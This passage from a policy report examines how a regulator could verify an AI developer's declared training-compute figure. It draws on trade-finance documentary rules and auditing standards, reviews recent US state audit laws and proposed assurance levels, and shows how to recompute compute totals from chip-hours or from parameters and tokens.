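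The judge limited this exception. A bank that had already paid would have been protected if it had taken reasonable care and had no notice of the fraud. And if an innocent third party had bought Transea's claim to the money, the issuing bank would have had to pay that party despite the fraud. The Chartered Bank did not qualify as such a party because, on Sztejn's account, it was only Transea's collecting agent.

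Under English law, the fraud exception applies only if the seller itself was dishonest. In *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada*, a British company sold parts for a glass-fibre plant to a buyer in Peru, under a letter of credit that required shipment by 15 December 1976. The goods went on board on the 16th. An employee of the shipping company's agents covered the date on the bill of lading with correction fluid and wrote in the 15th. The Royal Bank of Canada, which had confirmed the letter of credit, refused to pay. According to *American Accord* (2025), an account by Penningtons Manches Cooper, the law firm that represented the Peruvian bank, the trial judge found that the employee had committed fraud but that there was too little evidence that the seller knew.

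The Court of Appeal supported the refusal, reasoning that a bank need not accept a worthless forgery and so need not accept a genuine bill of lading that a third party had fraudulently completed. In 1982 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. Lord Diplock held that letters of credit exist so that sellers can be certain of payment while they still control their goods. The bank may refuse only if the seller presents documents containing material statements that the seller knows are untrue, according to the case summary *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (2022). He noted that no English court appeared ever to have applied this exception.

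Courts keep the exception narrow because exporters ship their goods relying on the bank's promise to pay. If an accusation of fraud could stop payment, any buyer who regretted the price would have a reason to make one, and the bank would have to judge a dispute about goods it had never seen. Ellinger (1962), in *Notes of Cases*, wanted the exception narrower still, with bankers ignoring any fraud that went beyond the terms of the letter of credit. The Court of Appeal's view also has some merit, since a bank that pays on a worthless document gets no security for its money. But English courts have kept the stricter rule, and in 2001 the Court of Appeal held that a bank cannot refuse a document merely because it is legally void.

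### Why traders accept the risk

Traders accept these rules partly because the documents come from companies with different interests. A seller gains from a false bill of lading, but the shipping company gains little and may have to pay for missing goods, as Neptune's case shows. This protection fails when the issuer has not checked the goods, as with Transea's crates, or when the parties collude. The Peruvian buyer had asked the British seller to double its price to $662,086 and send the extra half to an account in Miami, in breach of Peru's currency controls. Because both sides wanted the false price, the invoice could match the letter of credit, and comparing the documents would not have exposed the scheme. The courts refused to enforce the extra half.

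Fixed definitions also prevent many disputes. Under UCP 600, "about" before a quantity allows 10% more or less, and "on or about" a date allows five days before or after. A "clean" bill of lading has no note of defects in the goods or packaging. Bank staff can apply these definitions without knowing anything about the goods.

The parties also know beforehand who will bear a loss. The bank can disclaim responsibility for the goods because the buyer has agreed to pay against documents. A buyer who dislikes this risk can insist on an inspection, buy insurance or offer a lower price. After the bank pays, the buyer can still sue the seller. In one case in the ICC's digital library, a letter of credit called for cloth of 65% rayon and 35% wool, and the issuing bank paid on allegedly forged documents about the cloth's content. The company that applied for the letter of credit then sued the supplier.

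Above all, the goods eventually arrive and the buyer can check them. Austracan learned that it was 258 cartons short only 40 days after the date on the bill of lading. A buyer who receives rubbish can sue, stop dealing with the seller and warn others. Over many shipments, traders also learn which sellers and inspectors to trust, so they have some idea of how often documents that look right are false. Large trade-finance frauds have still happened, but a seller that lies about its goods must usually expect someone to inspect them.

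### A set of documents for a training run

If the Commission asked the developer in the opening example to support its figure of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP with documents of this kind, the set might look like this.

| Document | Nearest trade document | Issuer | What the issuer could vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of training compute, broken down by activity | Invoice | The developer, over a named executive's signature | The whole total, but the developer has the most to gain from a low one |
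| Usage statement | Bill of lading | Each cloud provider or data-centre operator | Which chips the developer had, how many and when |
| Examiner's certificate | Inspection certificate | A firm that the Commission names | The records it read and the total it calculated from them |
| Statement of origin | Certificate of origin | Whoever supplied an earlier model or synthetic data | What the developer obtained from that supplier |
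| Capability test report | Inspection certificate | An evaluator that the Commission names | How one version of the model performed on listed tests |
| List of every run and cluster, stating that there were no others | None | The developer, over the same signature | Completeness, on the developer's word alone |

The usage statement would need the same caution as a bill of lading. A cloud provider might certify that it supplied 10,000 chips from 1 to 31 March, "said by the customer to be for training" a particular model. The provider knows that it supplied the chips but relies on the customer for their purpose, as a carrier relies on the shipper for the number of cartons in a sealed container.

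The Commission could also borrow several of the banks' rules. It should name the examiner instead of asking for an "independent" one, and its definition of training compute should settle whether synthetic data counts. Every document should identify the same version of the model. Every condition should specify a document showing that it has been met, because an official cannot examine a requirement that says only that the model must be safe. If the file fails, the developer should receive one notice, by a fixed date, listing every problem.

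This set could have exposed the omission in the opening example, but only if the Commission's request covered a rental used to generate the synthetic text. Suppose the developer generated the text in January and did its main run in March, both on chips rented from the same provider. If the Commission asks the provider only about the March rental, all the documents agree and the file passes. If it asks about every chip the developer rented that year, the usage statement shows a January rental that is missing from the developer's list of runs, and the official can ask about the discrepancy. But if the developer generated the text on its own chips, no outside issuer knows about it, and the file passes whatever the Commission asks the provider.

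### How far the analogy holds

The official can check a file like this without seeing the weights, code or training data, so the usual secrecy and security objections to inspection are much weaker. A small staff could compare the documents with a list in a few days, leaving the technical work to the examiner and the evaluator. A developer that wanted to lie would have to deceive or recruit other companies, each with its own liability, or hide the work from all of them. Honest developers, who now have to guess what will satisfy the Commission, would know exactly what to produce and when to expect an answer.

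The analogy is weakest on who bears the loss. An importer chooses to pay against documents, decides which ones to require and can price the risk, whereas the people harmed by a misdeclared model have no such choice. A bank can ignore whether the bristles are really bristles because its customer has agreed to reimburse it either way. If a regulator ignored whether a developer's claims were true, the loss would fall on people who had never agreed to bear it. The Commission is closer to the buyer's position than to the bank's, and it acts for people who cannot inspect anything themselves, so it should not copy Article 34.

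For the same reason, the Commission should not copy the narrow fraud exception. Courts make banks pay innocent sellers even on false documents because exporters need to be certain of payment. Suppose a cloud provider's employee falsifies a usage statement without the developer's knowledge, and the model's true total is above 10^25 FLOP. The developer's innocence is relevant to any fine, but it doesn't change what the model can do. The Commission should act on the true figure as soon as it has it, whoever was at fault and however good the documents looked.

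A buyer can eventually check the documents by counting the cartons that arrive, but the Commission cannot check a compute figure by examining the finished model, which contains no record of how many operations its training used. Discovering a dangerous capability after release would not show whether the figure was right either. The Commission could therefore accept false files for years without finding out, and it would never learn how often files that look right are wrong. As a substitute for delivery, it could choose some accepted files at random and investigate them in depth, with access to the original records and the people who ran the training. The random audits that Townsend described would then measure how reliable the documents are, as well as deter lies.

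A dishonest exporter also lies in the opposite direction from a dishonest developer near the threshold, because the exporter overstates what it shipped and the developer leaves work out. The buyer therefore checks for missing goods, while the Commission has to look for work that the file omits. A bill of lading is useful evidence that a container went on board, but no shipping document certifies that a company loaded nothing on any other ship. The Commission would need something very like that to show that a developer did no work beyond what it reported.

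Independent parties are also harder to find in AI. Some developers own their data centres and so issue their own usage statements, as if the exporter also owned the ship. A cloud provider that has invested in the developer, or depends on it for much of its revenue, is only slightly more independent.

The banks' method suits a business customer much better than it suits a regulator. A company that wants to build a model into its own product can choose which documents to require and negotiate a price that reflects the remaining risk. Once it receives the model, it can test it on its own work, much as an importer inspects a shipment. If the tests show that the model performs worse than the developer promised, the company can sue under the contract. A customer who cares mainly about performance could reasonably rely on well-drafted documents, followed by a trial period before the final payment.

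## How auditors rely on what management tells them

Of the documents for a training run, the examiner's certificate would best support the compute total. An official who worked like a bank would accept the certificate if it looked right, without asking how the examiner knew. But an examiner learns most of what it knows about a developer from that developer. Financial auditors are in the same position, because the client's staff write the records that auditors read and answer their questions. The auditing profession has developed rules on how far to believe a client, what else to check, and how to word the result so that readers can tell how much work the auditor did.

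### From a claim to a worded conclusion

Accountants examine many things besides accounts, such as a company's emissions figures or its compliance with a law. The main international standard for this work is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in its current form in 2013. Each examination involves three parties: the company responsible for the facts, the examiner, and the people who will rely on the result.

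The examiner first settles what it is examining, such as the computation used to train one named model. It then needs criteria, the rules for measuring that subject. The standard requires criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable criteria should lead different examiners to reasonably consistent results. A list of the training activities that count could pass this test. An examiner without suitable criteria should refuse the job.

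The company's management then measures the subject against the criteria and states the result, which accountants call an assertion. The examiner gathers evidence on whether the assertion contains a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect a reader's decision, and reports a conclusion in writing. Because management makes the claim and the examiner only tests it, the company remains responsible for the figure and the examiner never has to check its own calculation.

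### How much work the wording implies

Under reasonable assurance, the examiner identifies where the assertion could be wrong and tests those points until only a low risk of material error remains. The examiner then gives a positive conclusion that begins "in our opinion". Under limited assurance, the examiner mostly questions staff and checks whether the figures look plausible, and investigates further only if something seems wrong. The examiner then reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error. The standard requires a limited-assurance report to state that the examiner did less work and that the assurance is substantially lower.

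A third kind of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, gives no assurance. It falls under a separate standard, ISRS 4400. The accountant carries out a list of steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion.

| Engagement | Typical wording | Likely work on a compute figure | What remains for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the figure is fairly stated in all material respects" | Tests the logs and the systems that produce them, and asks outside suppliers to confirm usage | A low risk of material error |
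| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure is materially misstated" | Interviews engineers, repeats the main calculation and follows up oddities | A considerably higher risk |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared 12 invoices with the developer's summary and found one difference" | Only the listed steps | Deciding whether they were the right steps and what the findings mean |

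The limited wording, "Nothing has come to our attention," is easy to misread as a finding that nothing is wrong, when it may only mean that the examiner looked at very little. The standards attach no percentages to either level of assurance, so the figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 declarations are false and that either kind of examination wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. If limited assurance catches 40% of the false declarations, 6.6% of the declarations that pass are still false. If reasonable assurance catches 80%, the share is 2.3%. A relying party that can tolerate at most a 4.8% chance of error, as in one of the earlier examples, would need reasonable assurance.

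Agreed-upon procedures may suit a regulator with technical staff better than limited assurance. The regulator can write the steps itself, and it learns exactly what the accountant did. A regulator without such staff should avoid these procedures, because it would have to judge for itself whether the steps were enough.

### The letter that management signs

Near the end of a financial audit, the auditor asks management for a signed letter. The international standard, ISA 580, requires the letter to come from people who are responsible for the accounts and know the facts, usually the chief executive and the finance director. The signatories confirm that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, that they have given the auditor all relevant information and access, and that the company has recorded all its transactions. The auditor can ask for further statements on particular points,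 such as known lawsuits. The letter must be dated close to the date of the auditor's report, but not after it.

The auditor needs a signed letter from management because searching a company's files cannot prove that they are complete, and management may know whether anything is missing. An executive who has to sign may also check more carefully than one who answers a question in a meeting, and a refusal to sign is a warning.

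The letter comes from the people whose claim is being examined, so ISA 580 treats it as necessary evidence but never as enough on its own for any matter it covers. Even a letter from honest managers does not reduce the other work the auditor must do.

If the letter conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to investigate. An auditor who begins to doubt management's honesty also has to reconsider everything else management said, since the same people supplied the explanations and many of the records. If management refuses to confirm the core points, or the auditor concludes that the confirmation can't be trusted, the auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts. ISAE 3000 has a similar rule and also lets the examiner withdraw.

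A chief executive could in good faith sign an inaccurate letter about a training run, because chief executives rarely know what every cluster was doing at a given time. The person who controls the clusters should sign too. Their letter should cover the developer's list of every run and cluster, including those of affiliated companies, and confirm that the examiner received the complete usage records and that nothing was deleted from them.

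### One report for many customers

A company that processes data for others, such as a payroll bureau or a cloud provider, usually hires one auditor and gives the report to all its customers' auditors, so that they don't each have to visit. ISAE 3402 is the international standard for such reports when the provider's work affects its customers' financial accounts. In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2, which covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

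A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider might give the Commission the provider's SOC 2 report to support its usage records. Whether the report helps depends mainly on its scope. If it covers only security, the auditor tested matters such as who could log in and did not need to test whether the provider metered chip use correctly. Several leading AI developers have SOC 2 reports of their own, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, but an ordinary security report on a developer is not evidence of its compute total.

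The official should then check the dates. A Type 1 report describes the provider's controls and assesses their design as of a single day. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. If the period ended on 30 September and the training run lasted until 15 November, the report does not cover the last six weeks of the run. The provider's management often fills such a gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

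The provider's report may also leave out relevant work done by a subcontractor, such as one that runs the data centre or the metering software. Under the "carve-out" method, the report names the subcontractor's services but excludes its controls, so the reader needs a separate report from the subcontractor. The auditor's conclusion may assume that customers operate certain controls themselves. If the provider leaves it to customers to label their jobs by project, its report supports the total number of chip-hours but not the division between models, because the developer wrote the labels.

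Sharing one report avoids much duplicated work, and a provider that pays for only one audit can afford a more thorough one. But any mistake the auditor makes then affects everyone who relies on the report.

### A compute declaration under examination

An examiner could apply these rules to the developer from the opening example. Its assertion, with invented details, might read:

> We used 8.4 × 10^24 floating-point operations, measured under the attached criteria, to train Model A, version 1.0, up to its release on 1 June 2026. The total includes every run and cluster that contributed to the model.

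The attached criteria might be:

- Count pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on any chips, whoever owned them.
- Start with the first job that produced data for this model, and stop at release.
- Include an abandoned run if the final model used its weights or its output.
- Treat an error as material if correcting it would move the total across 10^25 or change it by more than 5%.

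The last rule mentions the threshold because a percentage alone could mislead. The declared figure is 1.6 × 10^24 below the threshold, so the actual compute would have to be 19% higher than declared to reach it. If the declared figure were 9.8 × 10^24, an error of just over 2% would be enough.

After a full examination, the examiner might conclude:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement of the training compute for Model A is fairly stated, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria.

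After a limited one, it might write:

> Based on the work described in this report, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the statement is materially misstated under the criteria.

In the example, the developer left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and the true total under these criteria is 1.04 × 10^25. An examiner that found this would ask for a correction and, if the developer refused, conclude that the statement was wrong. But an examiner doing limited work might check only the main run and honestly issue the second conclusion.

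The developer could also obtain the first conclusion honestly by choosing different criteria. If the criteria covered only "the main training run", 8.4 × 10^24 would be correct and a thorough examiner would have to say so, but the opinion would be almost useless to the Commission. A relying party should therefore write or approve the criteria before the work starts, and anyone who receives a finished report should read the criteria before the conclusion.

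The direction in which an examiner compares records also matters. To check whether a listed item is real, auditors start from the list and look for the record behind it. They test whether the list is complete by starting from the records and checking that each item appears on it. Suppose the developer's cluster ran 4,000 jobs during the period, 40 of which generated the missing synthetic text. An examiner that picks 60 jobs at random has about a 55% chance of missing all 40. Each of the 40 used about 2.75 × 10^22 operations, so checking every job above 10^22 would find them all. If the developer generated the text on a cluster the examiner didn't know about, neither method would find the jobs, and the examiner would have to rely on the signed letter.

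### What Illinois and California now require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits from 2028 for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. California enacted two laws in September, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria for designating expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations.

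The Illinois auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on managing catastrophic risk, which requires a published safety framework and reports on new models. The auditor does not examine the compute figure itself, although that figure helps determine whether an audit is required. A developer that wrongly puts its largest model at 9 × 10^25 operations would escape the requirement, so there would be no auditor to notice the error. The Illinois total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but, unlike the European recital, doesn't mention synthetic data.

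Illinois gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without copies will find it harder to defend its conclusion later. AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access but requires their reports to disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, according to the statute's text as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final text of SB 813, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no right of access either.

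Illinois forbids developers and their auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and SB 813 forbid making the auditor's payment depend on the result. AB 1405 has more detailed rules. From 2029, registered auditors may not audit systems they materially designed or operated, or assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the developer while working on its audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them accept an offer the day after the work ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

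None of the three laws specifies how much an auditor may accept on the developer's word. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", without naming any. The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", a conclusion it could reach with either reasonable or limited assurance. The published report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed, although the developer may redact the report. Readers may be able to tell from this description whether the auditor tested records or mainly interviewed staff. California requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but few exist yet for frontier AI.

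The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any developer subject to the audit duty. The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the safety framework, but this would cover a false compute figure only if it counted as such a statement.

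SB 813 gives developers a different reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive. An earlier draft would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for the least demanding certifier, so dropping it was sensible.

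### The levels that AVERI proposes

Since these laws do not set a level of assurance, a regulator could take one from *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), which defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its lead author, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published it as he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

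| Level | Rough cost | What the auditor relies on | Training runs that the developer hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Largely the company's own statements, plus tests of one system | Cannot detect them |
| AAL-2, several months or more | $1 million or more | Mainly direct evidence, including samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its compute | Cannot detect them |
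| AAL-3, several years | Several million dollars a year | Full access, continuous monitoring and detailed accounts of compute use | Detects major ones |
| AAL-4, continuous | Several million dollars a year | Checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Detects even fairly small ones |

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Early pilots have reached AAL-1, though some other professions would not call such a limited exercise an audit. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible when the paper appeared, but it suggested that they might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon.

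The recommended levels would therefore do little to show whether a compute declaration is complete. At the lower levels, auditors will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust, because compute use is technically hard to track properly. An AAL-2 auditor might find the omitted reinforcement learning in the compute records, but the paper describes no reliable way for that auditor to find a run missing from those records. A regulator mainly worried about hidden training would need AAL-3. Until auditors can offer that, the regulator should treat a lower-level report as evidence only about the work the developer disclosed.

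A single level for a whole audit can also mislead, because an auditor might carefully reproduce a developer's capability tests but accept its compute figure from a letter by management. Whatever the report's overall level, the relying party should ask what evidence supports each claim it intends to use.

### Who pays the auditor

The audited company pays for most financial audits, and the laws in Illinois and California allow the same for AI. This is practical because the developer has the money, creates the need for the audit, and can arrange it without waiting for a public budget. But an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that competition for such contracts could turn audits into rubber stamps, as it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*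 (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research showing that such financial ties bias auditors' findings in management's favour. It also cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it.

The problem may be worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can lose one with little effect on its income. A specialist with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one and that client left, and a ban on tying the fee to the result would not change that. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for AAL-2 auditors to have varied sources of income, but that will be hard for specialists until more companies need audits.

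Auditors can depend on developers for more than fees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Another nonprofit, SecureBio, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, although the standard it follows says that at least 20 are often necessary. Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic as evaluators, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must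 be. The Illinois law partly does this by requiring audits from 2028, but it sets no minimum length for them.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. By AVERI's estimates, $10 million would buy up to ten AAL-2 audits. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period so that none grew too close to a single developer.

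With the fund, an assessor's next contract would no longer depend directly on its findings. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the results can stop paying, and under the proposal an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would set up the fund. Each company's contribution would also depend on how much of its capital spending it attributes to general-purpose AI, which is another claim that somebody would have to check. A compulsory levy would keep developers from withdrawing their contributions, but it would need legislation.

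Insurers could pay for audits instead of the company being audited. They lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they want accurate audits, and *Frontier AI Auditing* considers this option promising. However, an insurer's loss stops at the limit of its policy, so it has little reason to pay for protecting anyone else. From AAL-3 upwards, the paper would require someone other than the audited company to pay. It recommends no particular arrangement at lower levels because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, apart from a few studies such as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

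AVERI has potential conflicts of interest. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain if audits became common.

For a regulator, who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays the fee. If the Commission names the auditor, it can also set the fee in advance and recover it from the developer. The auditor would then depend on the Commission's opinion of it for future work. The Commission would also have to set the minimum time and access for each audit, since an auditor with four days and no usage records would have to rely on what management told it, regardless of who was paying.

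## Recomputing a declared training-compute figure

An examiner with enough time and the right records can recompute a training-compute total with simple multiplication. It is harder to decide which work to include and to find inputs that did not come from the developer.

### What counts towards the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave the developer in the opening example little room to argue that its synthetic text does not count. Their general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the generation of synthetic data that is not public. The developer's text generation and reinforcement learning therefore both count, which puts its model over the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act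 authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission did not follow Erben and colleagues on every point.

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including output the developer threw away | Does not count if other models could learn from the same data |
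| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not count | Does not count, for the same reason |
| Distillation: training the larger model that the new one imitates | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Usually does not count |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | Does not count |
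| Earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Counts | Counts in part; for some methods, only the largest earlier model |
| Testing the model | Need not count | Does not count |

Two of the Commission's exemptions could hide a lot of computation. One is for public data. If the developer in the example published its synthetic text, it could leave out the computation used to generate it, and the total would fall back below the threshold. The Commission exempts public data because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text from other text it collects. That is a good reason to excuse a developer that downloaded somebody else's text, but it is weak when the developer generated the text itself and knows what it used.

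The exemption for distillation could matter more. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model that it never sells, then use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model to imitate it. The developer would still have to count the compute used to generate private text for the small model, but not the compute used to train the large one. The small model's declared total could then be accurate under the guidelines but a poor indicator of its capabilities. The Commission would have to use its power to designate a model as risky regardless of its compute.

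A declared total also needs a date. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model once the large pre-training run starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life, and expects the developer to keep monitoring the total. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could pass the threshold through an update six months later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

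### What should come with the figure

In a notification that a model will cross the threshold, the European Commission asks only for the estimated total compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer reached it. Erben and colleagues want five items of evidence: the chips, their expected efficiency, the estimation method, the range of planned durations, and a timeline with milestones and an expected completion date. The developer would describe the chips and their efficiency separately for each training phase, and would state the number format and the expected rate of hardware failures.

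The milestones would let an official ask partway through training how much computation the developer had used and compare it with the forecast. The study cites Meta's published account of its Llama 3 models as an example of such documentation, although Meta left out the training timeline and some details of the data. Large developers can therefore produce most of this material.

Erben and colleagues would also require every developer to estimate total training compute in two ways, from the chips and from the model. The Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so an official who wants a second estimate will have to ask for it.

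The 30% margin matters near the threshold because a developer that reports 8.4 × 10^24 in good faith could have used up to 1.09 × 10^25. In the opening example, the true total is 24% above the declared one, which is within the margin. But the Commission allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, so it does not excuse leaving out work that the developer knows it did. For any figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, an official should ask how uncertain the estimate is and whether it is likely to be too high or too low. The Commission already expects developers to document this uncertainty.

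### Counting from the chips

The first method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can do per second. Chips never sustain it during training, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve, which is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben and colleagues.

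Suppose the developer in the opening example used 5.9 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours for its main run, at 40% utilisation (both figures are invented). An H100 has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so the run used 5.9 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The examiner must know which number format the developer used, because a chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a developer mixed formats and cannot separate the operations by format, Erben and colleagues suggest using the chip's peak speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

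### Counting from the model

The second method needs no information about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) that the model processes during training. In the forward pass, the model multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass calculates how each part of the model contributed to the error, and it takes four. The training program multiplies the error signal by the parameter and adds the result to a sum that it passes to the layer before. It also multiplies the error signal by the original input, to calculate how the parameter should change, and adds the result to a total for the whole batch of text. The program changes the parameter only once per batch, so that step adds almost no computation.

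If the developer's model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens (also invented figures), the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13, or 8.4 × 10^24. This matches the estimate from the chips.

Generating text requires only the forward pass, so synthetic data takes about two operations per parameter per token. An older model with 110 billion parameters that wrote 5 trillion tokens would have used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer kept the best tenth of that text, an examiner who looked only at the training data would find 0.5 trillion synthetic tokens, calculate 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for them, and put the whole project at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The Commission's rule on discarded output prevents this mistake only if the examiner asks how much text the older model wrote as well as how much the developer used.

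The token count must include repeated passes over the data. One model in the Commission's guidelines trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so it processed about 10 trillion tokens. An examiner who used the size of the dataset would underestimate the training compute by a factor of 164.

A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into many groups, called experts, and passes each token through only a few of them. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should be the number of active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses.

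The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The Commission therefore recommends the formula only for "large" models, and counts a model as large if it has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. Because this test excludes practically no models, an examiner should ask about passage lengths whatever the model's size.

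The two methods can also treat repeated operations differently. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. The Commission lets developers leave this work out of the total, but the chips still do it. If the program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so an examiner who counted all of them would get a total a third too high.

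### Llama 3.1 405B

Two models from 2024 show how the methods work on real figures. They are old by current standards, but their developers published the necessary inputs, which few developers do.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Erben and colleagues use. Almost all the training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used passages of 131,000 tokens. When Erben and colleagues included the extra computation that long passages require, the total rose to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. The simple formula is therefore accurate enough for most purposes, unless a model trains mainly on very long passages.

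Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At peak speed, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so a total of 3.8 × 10^25 implies a utilisation of about 35%, which is well within the normal range. The hours are also plausible for the size of the cluster. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, which would take 78 days to accumulate that many hours, and large training runs usually last two to four months.

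An examiner without Meta's token count would have had to guess the utilisation. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. Applied to Meta's chip-hours, that assumption gives 5.5 × 10^25, which is 45% above the figure from the other method and therefore outside the Commission's 30% margin.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the European threshold. An examiner who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

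The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Measured against the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the implied utilisation is again about 35%. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation against that peak is only about 17%. An examiner who assumed 35% of the 8-bit peak would calculate 6.6 × 10^24 operations, twice the total from the other method. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, on which the main run would have taken 54 days.

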